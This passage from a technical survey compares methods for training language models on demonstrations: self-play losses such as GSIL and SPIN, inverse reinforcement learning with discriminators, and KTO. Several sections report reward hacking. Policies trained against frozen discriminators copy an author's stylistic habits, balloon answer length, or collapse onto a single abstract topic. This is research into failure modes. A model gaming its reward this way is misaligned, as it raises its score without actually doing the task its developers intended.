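Probabilities sum to one, so the changes in them sum to zero. On the first update, the model's own answers therefore contribute only noise, which cancels over many samples. With γ = 0, this leaves −(β/2) · E_data[∇log π(y|x)], the gradient of supervised fine-tuning multiplied by β/2. If the sampler runs at a lower temperature than the policy, its answers come from a different distribution and the noise does not fully cancel.

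The two methods part ways once the policy has moved. For β = 1 and γ = 0, the expected gradient simplifies to

−Σ_y (1 − σ(log-ratio)) · [π_data(y|x) − π(y|x)] · ∇log π(y|x).

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem of this form, but prints the sampler's probability where the current policy's should be. The two are equal only at the first step. Supervised fine-tuning has the same expected gradient without the factor 1 − σ. In expectation, it also lowers the probability of answers that the policy gives more often than the demonstrators do, and GSIL differs only in how much weight it gives each discrepancy. The factor 1 − σ starts at one half, then falls towards 0 for answers that have become much more likely and rises towards 1 for answers that have become much less likely.

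If a GSIL run used a new sampler after every update, every log-ratio would always be zero and the run would just be slow, noisy supervised fine-tuning. The samples therefore have to be slightly out of date, but they can also become too old. In the SPACE experiments, Wang and colleagues kept training on one fixed set of samples and saw scores level off below those of a second round with new samples. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* reports the same pattern for SPIN.

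### How a demonstration can become less likely

SPIN follows the same three steps as GSIL, but with its pairwise loss on a demonstration y and the model's own answer y′:

−log σ(β · [log-ratio of y − log-ratio of y′])

SPIN uses the same formula as DPO but derives it from a two-player game instead of a model of human choice. One player scores answers to separate demonstrations from the old model's output. The other is the old model's successor, which should produce answers that get high scores. With a KL penalty that keeps the successor close to the old model, one network can fill both roles. The derivation works with any convex, decreasing function of the difference in score between a demonstration and the model's own answer. SPIN uses the logistic function because a linear one would drive the scores of the model's own answers down without limit.

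SPIN always pushes on the demonstration and the model's answer with equal strength, and both pushes weaken as the gap between their log-ratios grows. For example, if β = 1 and the log-ratio has fallen to −3 for the demonstration and −8 for the model's answer, the gap is 5 and both pushes are weak.

| | GSIL, logistic | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start, with both log-ratios at 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
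| Loss at −3 and −8 | 3.049 | 0.007 |
| Upward push on the demonstration | 0.953 | 0.007 |
| Downward push on the model's answer | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

The demonstration is now 20 times less likely than it was at the start. SPIN's loss is almost zero and training has nearly stopped, whereas GSIL's loss has more than doubled and pushes the demonstration's probability back up at almost full strength.

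A demonstration's log-probability can fall even though every update pushes it up, because all answers share the same parameters. If g is the gradient of the demonstration's log-probability and g′ is that of the model's answer, a small SPIN update moves the parameters along g − g′, which changes the demonstration's log-probability in proportion to g·g − g·g′. This is negative when the two gradients overlap strongly and g′ is the larger, as can happen when two answers to the same question share much of their wording. GSIL's first updates carry the same risk, but its later updates push harder on a fallen demonstration and less on the model's answer. A small β weakens this correction. At β = 0.1 and the same log-ratios, the pushes on the demonstration and the model's answer are 0.57β and 0.31β.

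In Xiao and colleagues' training curves, the average log-ratio of the demonstrations fell below zero under SPIN and kept falling, even as the gap to the model's own answers widened. Under all six GSIL losses, it stayed positive and rose. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between SPIN and SPACE on another model. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why GSIL did better at mathematics and programming, where a demonstration is often a correct solution that the model should keep. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately from the other differences between SPIN and GSIL.

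### GSIL's scores and where its demonstrations came from

For their main experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on the UltraFeedback dataset. GSM8K consists of school math problems, HumanEval of programming tasks, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | GSIL, logistic |
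|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 28.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| HumanEval (%) | 26.8 | 31.7 | 36.6 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 40.4 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| MT-Bench | 6.25 | 6.47 | 6.89 |

HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so GSIL's 4.9-point lead over SPIN is a difference of eight tasks, which chance could easily produce. The lead over supervised fine-tuning is larger and appears with every GSIL loss. The KLIEP variant scored 36.0% on HumanEval, compared with 26.8% for supervised fine-tuning, which is puzzling because the two methods are equivalent in expectation when β = 1 and γ = 0. The tuned values of β and γ, or the effect of explicit bad examples when data are limited, must account for much of that gain.

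Further rounds had mixed effects. Over three rounds, HumanEval rose from 36.6% to 39.3% and then 42.2%, while GSM8K rose from 31.8% to 32.0% and then fell to 30.5%. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

They also trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on Anthropic-HH, a set of 170,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated GSIL's answers above the test set's preferred answers about 60% of the time, a higher rate than for SPIN or supervised fine-tuning. The published examples show that GPT-4 rewards evasive answers. When a user asked for an executive's home address, the GSIL model replied that it was not sure what the user meant, and GPT-4 rated this above SPIN's offer to look in a directory.

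GSIL doesn't train on rejected answers, but these experiments still depended on preference judgements, because the demonstrations were the preferred answers from two preference datasets. For each UltraFeedback prompt, GPT-4 scored four answers written by several models, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred answer. For Anthropic-HH, people chose the better of two answers. The SPIN paper and several later ones avoid this dependence by using UltraChat, a set of dialogues with no such selection step. OpenAI's Turbo models wrote these dialogues, though the SPIN paper repeatedly describes its data as human-annotated.

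### Later losses on the same data

With equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, SPACE's loss is exactly GSIL's logistic loss at β = 1 and γ = 0. The optimum at these settings is the demonstrators' distribution, so SPACE is a useful test of the theory. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 50,000 UltraChat dialogues for five rounds. The average over ten tests rose every round, from 48.4% before training to 52.4% at the end, while SPIN peaked at 49.3% in the third round and then declined. So the unscaled loss works in practice, and gains do not depend on a small β. Generating three or seven samples per demonstration helped in the first round but made no difference by the third, and seven samples almost quadrupled the training time.

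In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem with SPIN. In nearly half of their training pairs, the demonstration had the higher log-ratio but the lower probability, and generation depends on probability. Some mismatch is expected because a log-ratio measures change from the reference model, and an answer that rises from 1% to 10% is still less likely than one that falls from 50% to 40%. Their method, T-SPIN, drops the reference model and compares plain log-probabilities. It also adds a second comparison, which favours the latest samples over those of the initial model, so that some training signal remains when the latest samples resemble the demonstrations.

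Dropping the reference model changes the optimal policy. With the first comparison alone and the default scale, the optimal policy is proportional to the density ratio itself. The three answers with ratios of 3, 1 and 0.2 would get probabilities of 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05 instead of the demonstrators' 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the sampler already matched the demonstrators, all ratios would be 1 and the optimal policy would make every possible text equally likely. The second comparison counteracts this, but it does not make the demonstrators' distribution the optimum. T-SPIN nonetheless did better without the reference model than with it in every round. Trained on 50,000 demonstrations, it averaged 43.5% on ten tests, compared with 42.0% for supervised fine-tuning on 200,000. About four fifths of that lead comes from one test, IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions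 such as a word limit.

A third design limits how far any answer should move. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, replace the logistic loss with squared errors. Their method, SPIF, pulls β · log-ratio towards a fixed value 1/c for demonstrations and towards −1/c for the model's own answers. An answer that appears in both sets gets a compromise:

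β · log-ratio = (1/c) · (π_data − π_s) / (π_data + π_s)

This always lies between −1/c and 1/c, and it is zero where the two distributions agree. As with a scaled GSIL loss, the resulting probabilities need not sum to one, and Li and colleagues leave out the normalising constant. But the procedure still settles at the demonstrators' distribution. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the size of SPIN's gradients fell from around 10⁴ to around 10⁻⁴, as expected if both pushes vanish once the gap is wide, while SPIF's stayed between about 10 and 100.

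Discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), from Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, treats each demonstration as the right choice among all possible texts. Its loss is

−log π(y|x) + τ · log Σ_y′ π(y′|x)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over every text y′ and τ is a temperature. The second term is meant to penalise likely but wrong answers. At τ = 1, however, the sum is one, its logarithm is zero, and only supervised fine-tuning remains. For any other τ, the optimal policy is proportional to π_data^τ. With τ = 0.5 the three answers would get 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the policy would give the worst answer almost twice as often as the demonstrators do.

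Training in practice is quite different from this ideal because nobody can compute the sum. Guo and colleagues estimate it from two or four sampled answers per prompt at each step, combined with a running average of earlier estimates, without which scores were much worse. The loss therefore mainly lowers the probability of the sampled answers. For general chat training, they also deliberately made those answers worse by telling the sampler that it was an unhelpful assistant. DFT2, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, scores answers by log-probability per token. Its loss depends only on differences between scores, so, like SPIN's, it doesn't change when all the scores fall by the same amount.

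DFT scored 79.2% on the GSM8K mathematics test, compared with 77.7% for supervised fine-tuning on the same 395,000 examples. After training on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, it averaged 62.8% on seven general tests, compared with 61.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 63.0% for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on the full preference pairs. DPO was clearly ahead when GPT-4 judged open-ended answers. SPIN averaged only 57.8%, but Guo and colleagues, unlike SPIN's inventors, applied it to a model that had not yet had supervised fine-tuning.

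| Method | Loss compares | Model | Tests averaged | SPIN's best round (%) | Method's best round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | each answer with the sampler | Mistral-7B | 10 | 49.3 | 52.4 |
| T-SPIN | three answers with one another | Zephyr-7B | 10 | 41.1 | 43.5 |
| SPIF | each answer with a fixed target | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| SPIF | each answer with a fixed target | Qwen3-14B | 4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
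| DFT | a demonstration with all other texts | Mistral-7B | 7 | 57.8 | 62.8 |

The rows use different tests and data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

### When the model's answers are as good as the demonstrations

All these methods treat the model's own answers as bad, which becomes less accurate as the model improves. In the simplest case, a sample is identical to the demonstration. SPIN's loss for the pair is then log 2 for every policy, so the pair has no effect. GSIL's two terms add up to −log σ(f) − log(1 − σ(f)), which is smallest at f = 0, so with γ = 0 the pair pulls the log-ratio toward zero.

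When the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, SPIN's expected loss has its minimum at the current policy, as the SPIN paper proves. The SPACE and T-SPIN papers conclude instead that the loss becomes constant as the model approaches the demonstrators, so that any policy is optimal and training is unstable. That is true only if the two answers in each pair are identical. If they differ, each pair is equally likely to occur with the demonstration and the model's answer swapped. A policy that separates the two answers by a score difference of 2 then has an average loss of 1.13, against 0.69 for one that scores them equally.

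The instability probably has other causes. With a single demonstration per prompt, a network can memorise which of two equally good answers was labelled good. The comparisons may also have put SPIN at a disadvantage. The original method combined each round's new samples with those from the previous round, for a total of 100,000 from the second round on, whereas the T-SPIN experiments used only 50,000 new samples per round. In the original experiments, SPIN improved steadily over four rounds.

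A more serious problem arises when the model's answers are better than the demonstrations. Li and colleagues expect this for a sizeable share of prompts, and warn that it makes the training signal misleading. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the demonstrators 60% of the time. The density ratio is 0.75 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one. GSIL at β = 1 would lower the model's accuracy to 60%. SPIN's optimum raises each ratio to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 the model would be right only 0.02% of the time. Real training moves toward that optimum but stops far short of it.

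This is why these methods can improve a model only so far. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes SPIN as recovering a "demonstration-level policy". The SPIN paper acknowledges that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how much the model can improve, and suggests changing the target during training to get past this limit. Its results fit that explanation. The average over six tests rose from 58.1% to 63.2% in four rounds, with gains of 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and less in each later round. The SPIF results also fit. Training on UltraChat improved Qwen3-4B by 3.4 points but the stronger Qwen3-14B by only 1.1, although the larger model also had less room to improve on some of the tests.

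The ceiling applies to the distribution of answers, not strictly to their quality. A policy that matched the Anthropic-HH demonstrators exactly would win about half of its comparisons with them, and GSIL won about 60%. GPT-4's bias toward cautious answers may explain part of the excess. The altered scale and shift may explain another part, because they can lead a policy to make the demonstrators' rare mistakes less often than the demonstrators did. This effect helps only where good answers are more common among the demonstrations than among the model's own answers.

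Better demonstrations can matter more than a better loss. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat followed by DPO averaged 57.7%. Using UltraFeedback's preferred answers as the demonstrations instead, with the same DPO stage, raised the average by 5.3 points to 63.0%. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with DFT on those preferred answers added one point.

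## Learning an explicit reward from demonstrations

GSIL and SPIN score an answer by the policy's own log-ratio, so training produces a new policy but no separate reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers a separate reward under which the demonstrations score better than other answers, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. It is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for the behaviour. Economists who estimate people's preferences from their choices face the same problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two literatures together.

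### The adversarial loop

Many IRL methods for language models descend from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. A classifier and a policy work on the same objective in opposite directions. One round goes as follows:

1. Generate answers to the training prompts with the current policy.
2. Train the classifier, called the discriminator, to output D, the probability that an answer is a demonstration and not the policy's own.
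3. Convert D into a reward for each answer.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to raise the average reward, usually with a KL penalty towards the reference model.
5. Go back to step 1, because the policy now writes different answers.

Unlike in GSIL, the discriminator is a separate model, and the policy trains only on scores for its own answers, never on the text of demonstrations.

Step 3 can use different functions of the discriminator's output D as the reward. The log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), estimates the log density ratio and gives the reverse-KL objective. Other methods use log D or D itself. All three rank answers identically but give different training signals. An answer with D = 0.001 gets a reward of about −6.9 under either logarithm and 0.001 under plain D. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, prefer plain D because unbounded rewards make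 the policy's updates noisy.

Each policy update has to be small. With the log of the density ratio as reward and a penalty of strength β, solving step 4 exactly would give

π_new ∝ π_ref · (π_data / π_old)^(1/β).

Suppose β = 1 and the policy starts as the reference model. The first round then produces the demonstrators' distribution. The next discriminator cannot separate the two sources, so its reward is flat, and the next exact solution is the reference model again. With β below one, the swings grow from round to round. Small updates, with the discriminator refitted in between, settle instead at

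π ∝ π_data^(1/(1+β)) · π_ref^(β/(1+β)).

In the earlier example, demonstrators gave three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the sampler gave them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the loop settles at probabilities of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. If developers froze the first discriminator and optimised its reward fully, the policy would give answer A more than 99.99% of the time.

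A stored reward has three uses that a direct loss on demonstrations lacks. Developers can generate N answers and return the highest-scoring one (best-of-N) without changing the model, inspect the reward for mistakes, and train on prompts for which nobody has written an answer. But the last discriminator of a successful run is a poor reward to store, because by then it gives almost every answer the same score. Adversarial IRL, a 2018 variant of GAIL, avoids this by subtracting the policy's known log-probability inside the discriminator, much as Finn and colleagues did. The network's learned reward then stays informative even after the policy matches the demonstrations.

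### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour, which *Learning from Failures* (2025) calls a central limitation of IRL. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrators'. The KL penalty excludes that solution, because with zero reward the best policy is the reference model. Given β, the reference model and the demonstrators' exact probabilities, the reward would be determined up to a constant for each prompt, which has no effect on the policy.

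There is more freedom when the reward scores individual tokens. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002: behaviour determines such rewards only up to a potential, a number Φ attached to each unfinished text. Replacing the reward for a token that extends text s to text s′ by

r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where γ is a discount factor of at most one that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1, one could add 5 to the reward for opening an answer with "Sure" and subtract 5 from whatever token comes next. Every complete answer would keep its total. Token rewards on their own therefore can't show which word made an answer good.

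Limited data cause a larger ambiguity. If the demonstrations are correct, polite and long, a reward for any one of these qualities separates them from a weaker model's answers. What the discriminator learns depends on the texts it has to separate and the form of reward it can express, and the four designs below differ mainly in these two choices.

### Which texts to separate

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, where D is the discriminator's output. They train the discriminator once and use it for best-of-N selection, rather than alternating discriminator and policy updates, which they consider too unstable and computationally demanding for language models.

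The obvious way to train the reward is as a discriminator, with demonstrations as positives and the initial model's answers as negatives. But the demonstrations usually come from a different author, in this case GPT-4, and the discriminator can recognise that author's habits, such as favourite verbs or formatting. Maximising such a reward leads to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score by copying these habits without improving its answers. Taking the negatives from the fine-tuned model should worsen the problem, because fine-tuning has already closed part of the quality gap and the author's habits account for more of the remaining difference.

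Sun and van der Schaar instead train a discriminator to distinguish the initial model's answers from the fine-tuned model's, without using the demonstrations in this step. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same network, so the differences between them come from fine-tuning. Public reward models rated the answers this discriminator picked above those picked by the other two discriminators.

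The ideal reward here is the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the initial model's, which can be computed without training a classifier. Choosing answers by this log-ratio shifts the output further in the direction that fine-tuning took, and cannot reward a quality the model failed to learn in fine-tuning. If the trained classifier does better than the plain log-ratio, it must be because it smooths over noise in the two models' probabilities.

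The experiments used prompts from Anthropic-HH. GPT-2 was trained for harmlessness on 25,600 demonstrations, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma was trained for helpfulness on 42,700. GPT-4 compared the selected answers with those of two alternatives.

| Comparison | Task | Wins (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| against the fine-tuned model | harmlessness | 67.7 | 17.6 |
| against the fine-tuned model | helpfulness | 93.2 | 2.9 |
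| against selection by a preference-trained reward | harmlessness | 42.2 | 22.7 |
| against selection by a preference-trained reward | helpfulness | 31.8 | 38.3 |

The reward learned from demonstrations gives a large gain over plain fine-tuning, but using it requires generating many answers for each one returned. It beats a reward trained on human comparisons on one task and narrowly loses to it on the other. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which may have favoured the reward learned from them. The demonstrations themselves also contributed to the results, since DPO did better when it paired them with the initial model's answers than when it used the original human comparisons.

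### A reward inside the logits

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, need no discriminator. They rework an earlier method, inverse soft-Q-learning or IQLearn, into supervised fine-tuning with one extra term. For a demonstrated token a that extends text s to text s′, the loss is

−log π(a|s) + λ · (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γ·v(s′))².

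A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, then exponentiates and rescales these scores to get probabilities. The value v(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, so adding log π(a|s) to it gives the token's logit. The bracket is therefore the logit minus the discounted value of the next text. IQLearn defines this difference as the token's reward, up to a scale. The extra term, called a temporal-difference term because it links values at successive steps, therefore penalises large squared rewards and favours the smallest rewards that explain the demonstrations.

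Adding the same number to all the logits after a given text shifts v(s) but leaves the probabilities unchanged. These numbers play the role of the potential Φ. Plain fine-tuning (λ = 0) leaves them arbitrary, while the extra term links them to one another. With one demonstration per prompt, a network that could set each number freely would bring the term to zero without changing the policy, so the term can affect the policy only through parameters that different texts share.

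Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, school mathematics and translation, using T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. Task scores were slightly higher than with plain fine-tuning, and the gain in diversity was clearer, with less overlap between generated answers. When they trained on a small subset of one summarisation dataset, plain fine-tuning overfitted and the new loss did not. They did not compare the method with preference training.

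The method is relatively fast because it can run on a fixed dataset. For the largest T5 model, an update took 1.36 seconds, against 1.03 for plain fine-tuning. GAIL took 1.41 seconds, plus 1.82 for generating answers. GAIL was also stable on T5 only when it started from a fine-tuned model, and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

To test the reward itself, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a version on a mixture that included 10% of the model's own samples, then added up the token rewards of generated answers. These totals had a rank correlation of 0.64 with word overlap between a summary and its reference, 0.43 with translation quality, and only 0.17 with the correctness of mathematics answers. Rewards read from a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning had correlations near zero, as expected if their potentials are arbitrary. The extracted reward might help to rank summaries, but it is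 a poor measure of whether mathematics answers are correct.

### A reward model that takes turns with the policy

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a full reward model and a policy in alternation. Their objective is to find the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely:

maximise E_data[log π*_r(y|x)], where π*_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)) / Z(x)

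Substituting the formula for π*_r leaves E_data[r(x,y)] − log Z(x), plus a term that doesn't depend on the reward. The normalising constant Z(x) reappears, but training needs only the gradient of log Z(x), which equals the average gradient of the reward over the optimal policy's answers. We can estimate this average by sampling from the policy. Each update therefore raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's answers until the two effects balance.

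In practice, Zeng and colleagues replace this update with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating each demonstration as preferred to the policy's answer to the same prompt. The replacement is inexact because it estimates the ratio of the data to the current policy, while the original objective calls for the ratio to the reference model. If the loss were solved fully in every round, the policy would move back and forth as described above. In their dialogue runs, each round continues from the previous policy, which would avoid the problem if that policy also becomes the reference.

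Their first test was summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 10,000 demonstrations. The prompts came from the whole dataset, so the reward could also score summaries of posts that had no demonstration. The small model's win rate against the large one rose from 24% after supervised fine-tuning to 33%. The large model had been trained on human comparisons, so preference data influenced the demonstrations.

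For dialogue, they started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and used UltraChat. Two rounds raised the average over six tests from 60.0% to 62.8% and the MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.60. TruthfulQA accounted for more than 60% of the gain in the average. SPIN reached 6.16 on MT-Bench after one round, then fell sharply to 3.29. The original SPIN experiments showed no such collapse, so this run is weak evidence about SPIN. As with IQLearn, the gain is measured against plain fine-tuning, and the dialogue tests did not include a policy trained on human preferences.

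They also measured the reward model directly on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward gives the better of two answers the higher score.

| Reward | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| SPIN's log-ratio, second round | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 |
| Separate reward model, second round | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 |

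The separate model is far better on chat and reasoning, but no better than guessing on safety, probably because UltraChat was not built to teach refusals. This reward would be of little use for training on harmful prompts.

### A reward with eight readable inputs

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that limits what the reward can express by reducing each answer to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. The discriminator, D, is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 coefficients and an intercept. The reward is log D, and the policy maximises it with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 while the discriminator is repeatedly refitted to recent answers.

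Such a discriminator does no better than guessing if and only if the policy and the demonstrators have the same averages for all 44 quantities. PARED therefore chooses among rewards by ignoring everything else. Two answers with the same eight numbers get the same reward, even if one contains a factual error that the Gemma scorer did not detect.

GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 main demonstrations, although the paper's title refers to imitating humans. Half were for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with the chat model it started from, and the win rates from these comparisons exclude ties.

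| Training | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Gemma 3 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1 | 51.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then the mean of the two quality scores as reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

PARED improves on plain fine-tuning in both columns when it is applied after fine-tuning. The DPO row used demonstrations paired with a model's answers, so it isn't a comparison with human preference data. Learning how to weigh the features beat maximising the simple average of the two quality scores on Qwen, but lost to it by 14 points on Gemma. The learned weights are therefore not reliably better than using the scores directly, and the scores already include a finished chat model's judgement of quality.

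The improvement after fine-tuning may also not come from closer imitation. On Qwen, the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrators' roughly tripled during fine-tuning, while the judge's verdicts improved. Reranking with an offline version of the reward had a modest effect. The highest-scoring of 16 answers from another model beat a randomly chosen one 58% of the time.

A readable reward can also be written as code. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a reward program and revise it until it fits the demonstrations. They tested the method on simulated control and phone-app tasks, not on chat.

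### Discriminators that learn the wrong difference

Wiliński and colleagues used the discriminator's readable coefficients to diagnose a failure. When they froze the discriminator and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model against it, average answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The coefficients on length were positive because longer answers had originally been more likely to be demonstrations. By the end, the discriminator nearly always scored the policy's answers above real demonstrations, but the win rate was 58%. When they refitted the discriminator instead, answers stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate was 86%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 84% for the frozen discriminator and 85% for the refitted one.

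A related test supports Sun and van der Schaar's worry about authorship. PARED's features separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from another model's answers with an AUC (the chance that a random demonstration outscores a random model answer) of about 0.87. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets and only the instructions about the audience differed, the AUC fell to 0.68. Much of the original separation probably came from differences between the two models, even though the discriminator had only eight features.

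Damani and colleagues ran into the length problem in story writing. A discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories varied widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training steadier. Their full method also multiplies D by the result of an automatic check or a judge's verdict, so style is rewarded only if the answer passes. Without that second signal, the policy learned to fix bugs with small, human-looking edits but did not fix more bugs correctly. Damani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations show style directly but correctness only implicitly.

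Newer results suggest that this limit depends on the discriminator's size and on how long training runs. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model as the discriminator and its probability D as the only reward for well-formed answers. The policy writes out its reasoning, but the discriminator receives only the prompt and the final answer. As the policy matches easy features such as format, they stop being informative and the discriminator has to find others.

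On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the policy reached 72% with a 1.7-billion-parameter discriminator and 88% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Training with an exact checker reached 86%, though for fewer steps. Damani and colleagues had seen no meaningful improvement on a version of the same puzzle when the discriminator and policy each had 3 billion parameters. On four-digit multiplication, Bou and colleagues reached 95%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same bare answers reached 0.5%. Fine-tuning did better at deriving chemical formulas from a text notation for molecules, 94% to 82%, perhaps because that task needs less reasoning.

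A larger discriminator does not help if it stays fixed. Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write research abstracts using a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as the discriminator, and told it that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When they instead trained a 14-billion-parameter discriminator alongside the policy, without telling the discriminator the field, the policy wrote almost entirely biomedical abstracts on varied topics.

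Refitting can still fail if the discriminator stops detecting earlier exploits and the policy returns to them. For their hardest task, writing abstracts for grant proposals, Bou and colleagues mixed past answers into the discriminator's training data and computed rewards with a slowly updated copy of it. Biomedical researchers then mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of pairs, up from 44% before training. Performance still fluctuated during training.

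## Good and bad labels on single answers

GSIL, SPIN and the adversarial methods treat an answer as good or bad according to who wrote it. Users of a chat model can judge the answer by its quality instead. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all ask users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With such labels, a model's own answer can count as good, so demonstrators' skill no longer limits what the model can learn. But each label applies to one answer, and there is usually no second answer to the same prompt to compare it with. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, instead compares the answer with a reference point, an idea from behavioural economics.

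### From gambles to log-ratios

Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People do not value an outcome z by its absolute size, but as a gain or loss from some reference point z₀:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and −λ · (z₀ − z)^α for losses

In experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman found median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. The factor λ represents loss aversion, and an α below one means that each further dollar matters a little less. With a reference point of zero, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. A coin toss between the two averages −36, so a typical person would turn it down. The full theory also adjusts probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave that part out because people never see a model's whole distribution over answers.

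In KTO the outcome is an answer's log-ratio. The power α makes optimisation numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the curve with the logistic function σ(β(z − z₀)). Both curves are steepest at the reference point and flatten on either side. On the original curve, a gain of $200 is worth 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The logistic curve flattens much faster and eventually levels off completely, which happens sooner with a larger β. It is also symmetric, so its shape contains no loss aversion.

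Two weights can restore some asymmetry, λ_D for answers labelled good ("desirable") and λ_U for answers labelled bad. The full loss is

good answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β · (log-ratio − z₀))]

bad answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β · (z₀ − log-ratio))]

averaged over all labelled answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by loss aversion, so that a thumbs-down should pull harder than a thumbs-up. Yet both weights are 1 by default, as the same guide notes, and Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got better results by giving good answers slightly more total weight than bad ones. They suggest the opposite for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters most. Prospect theory therefore supplied the form of the loss, but its best-known finding plays no part in the default settings.

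### What the reference point replaces

Ethayarajh and colleagues define z₀ as the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model for the given prompt, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. They reason that people judge an answer against everything else the model might have written. DPO fits the same template, with the log-ratio of the rejected answer as its reference point.

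This choice also removes the normalising constant. For the optimal policy π*, every answer satisfies

β · log-ratio = r(x,y) − β · log Z(x).

Averaging both sides over the policy's answers gives

β · z₀ = (average reward of the policy's answers) − β · log Z(x),

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

β · (log-ratio − z₀) = r(x,y) − (average reward of the policy's answers).

In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal policy's average reward is 1.350 and its z₀ is 0.323. Answer A has a log-ratio of 0.973, so its distance from the reference point is 0.650, which equals its reward minus the average, 2 − 1.350. The policy's average reward is subtracted here, where DPO would subtract the second answer's reward. But the cancellation works only if each prompt has its own z₀, and in practice KTO does not compute one for each prompt.

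### Estimating the reference point from mismatched answers

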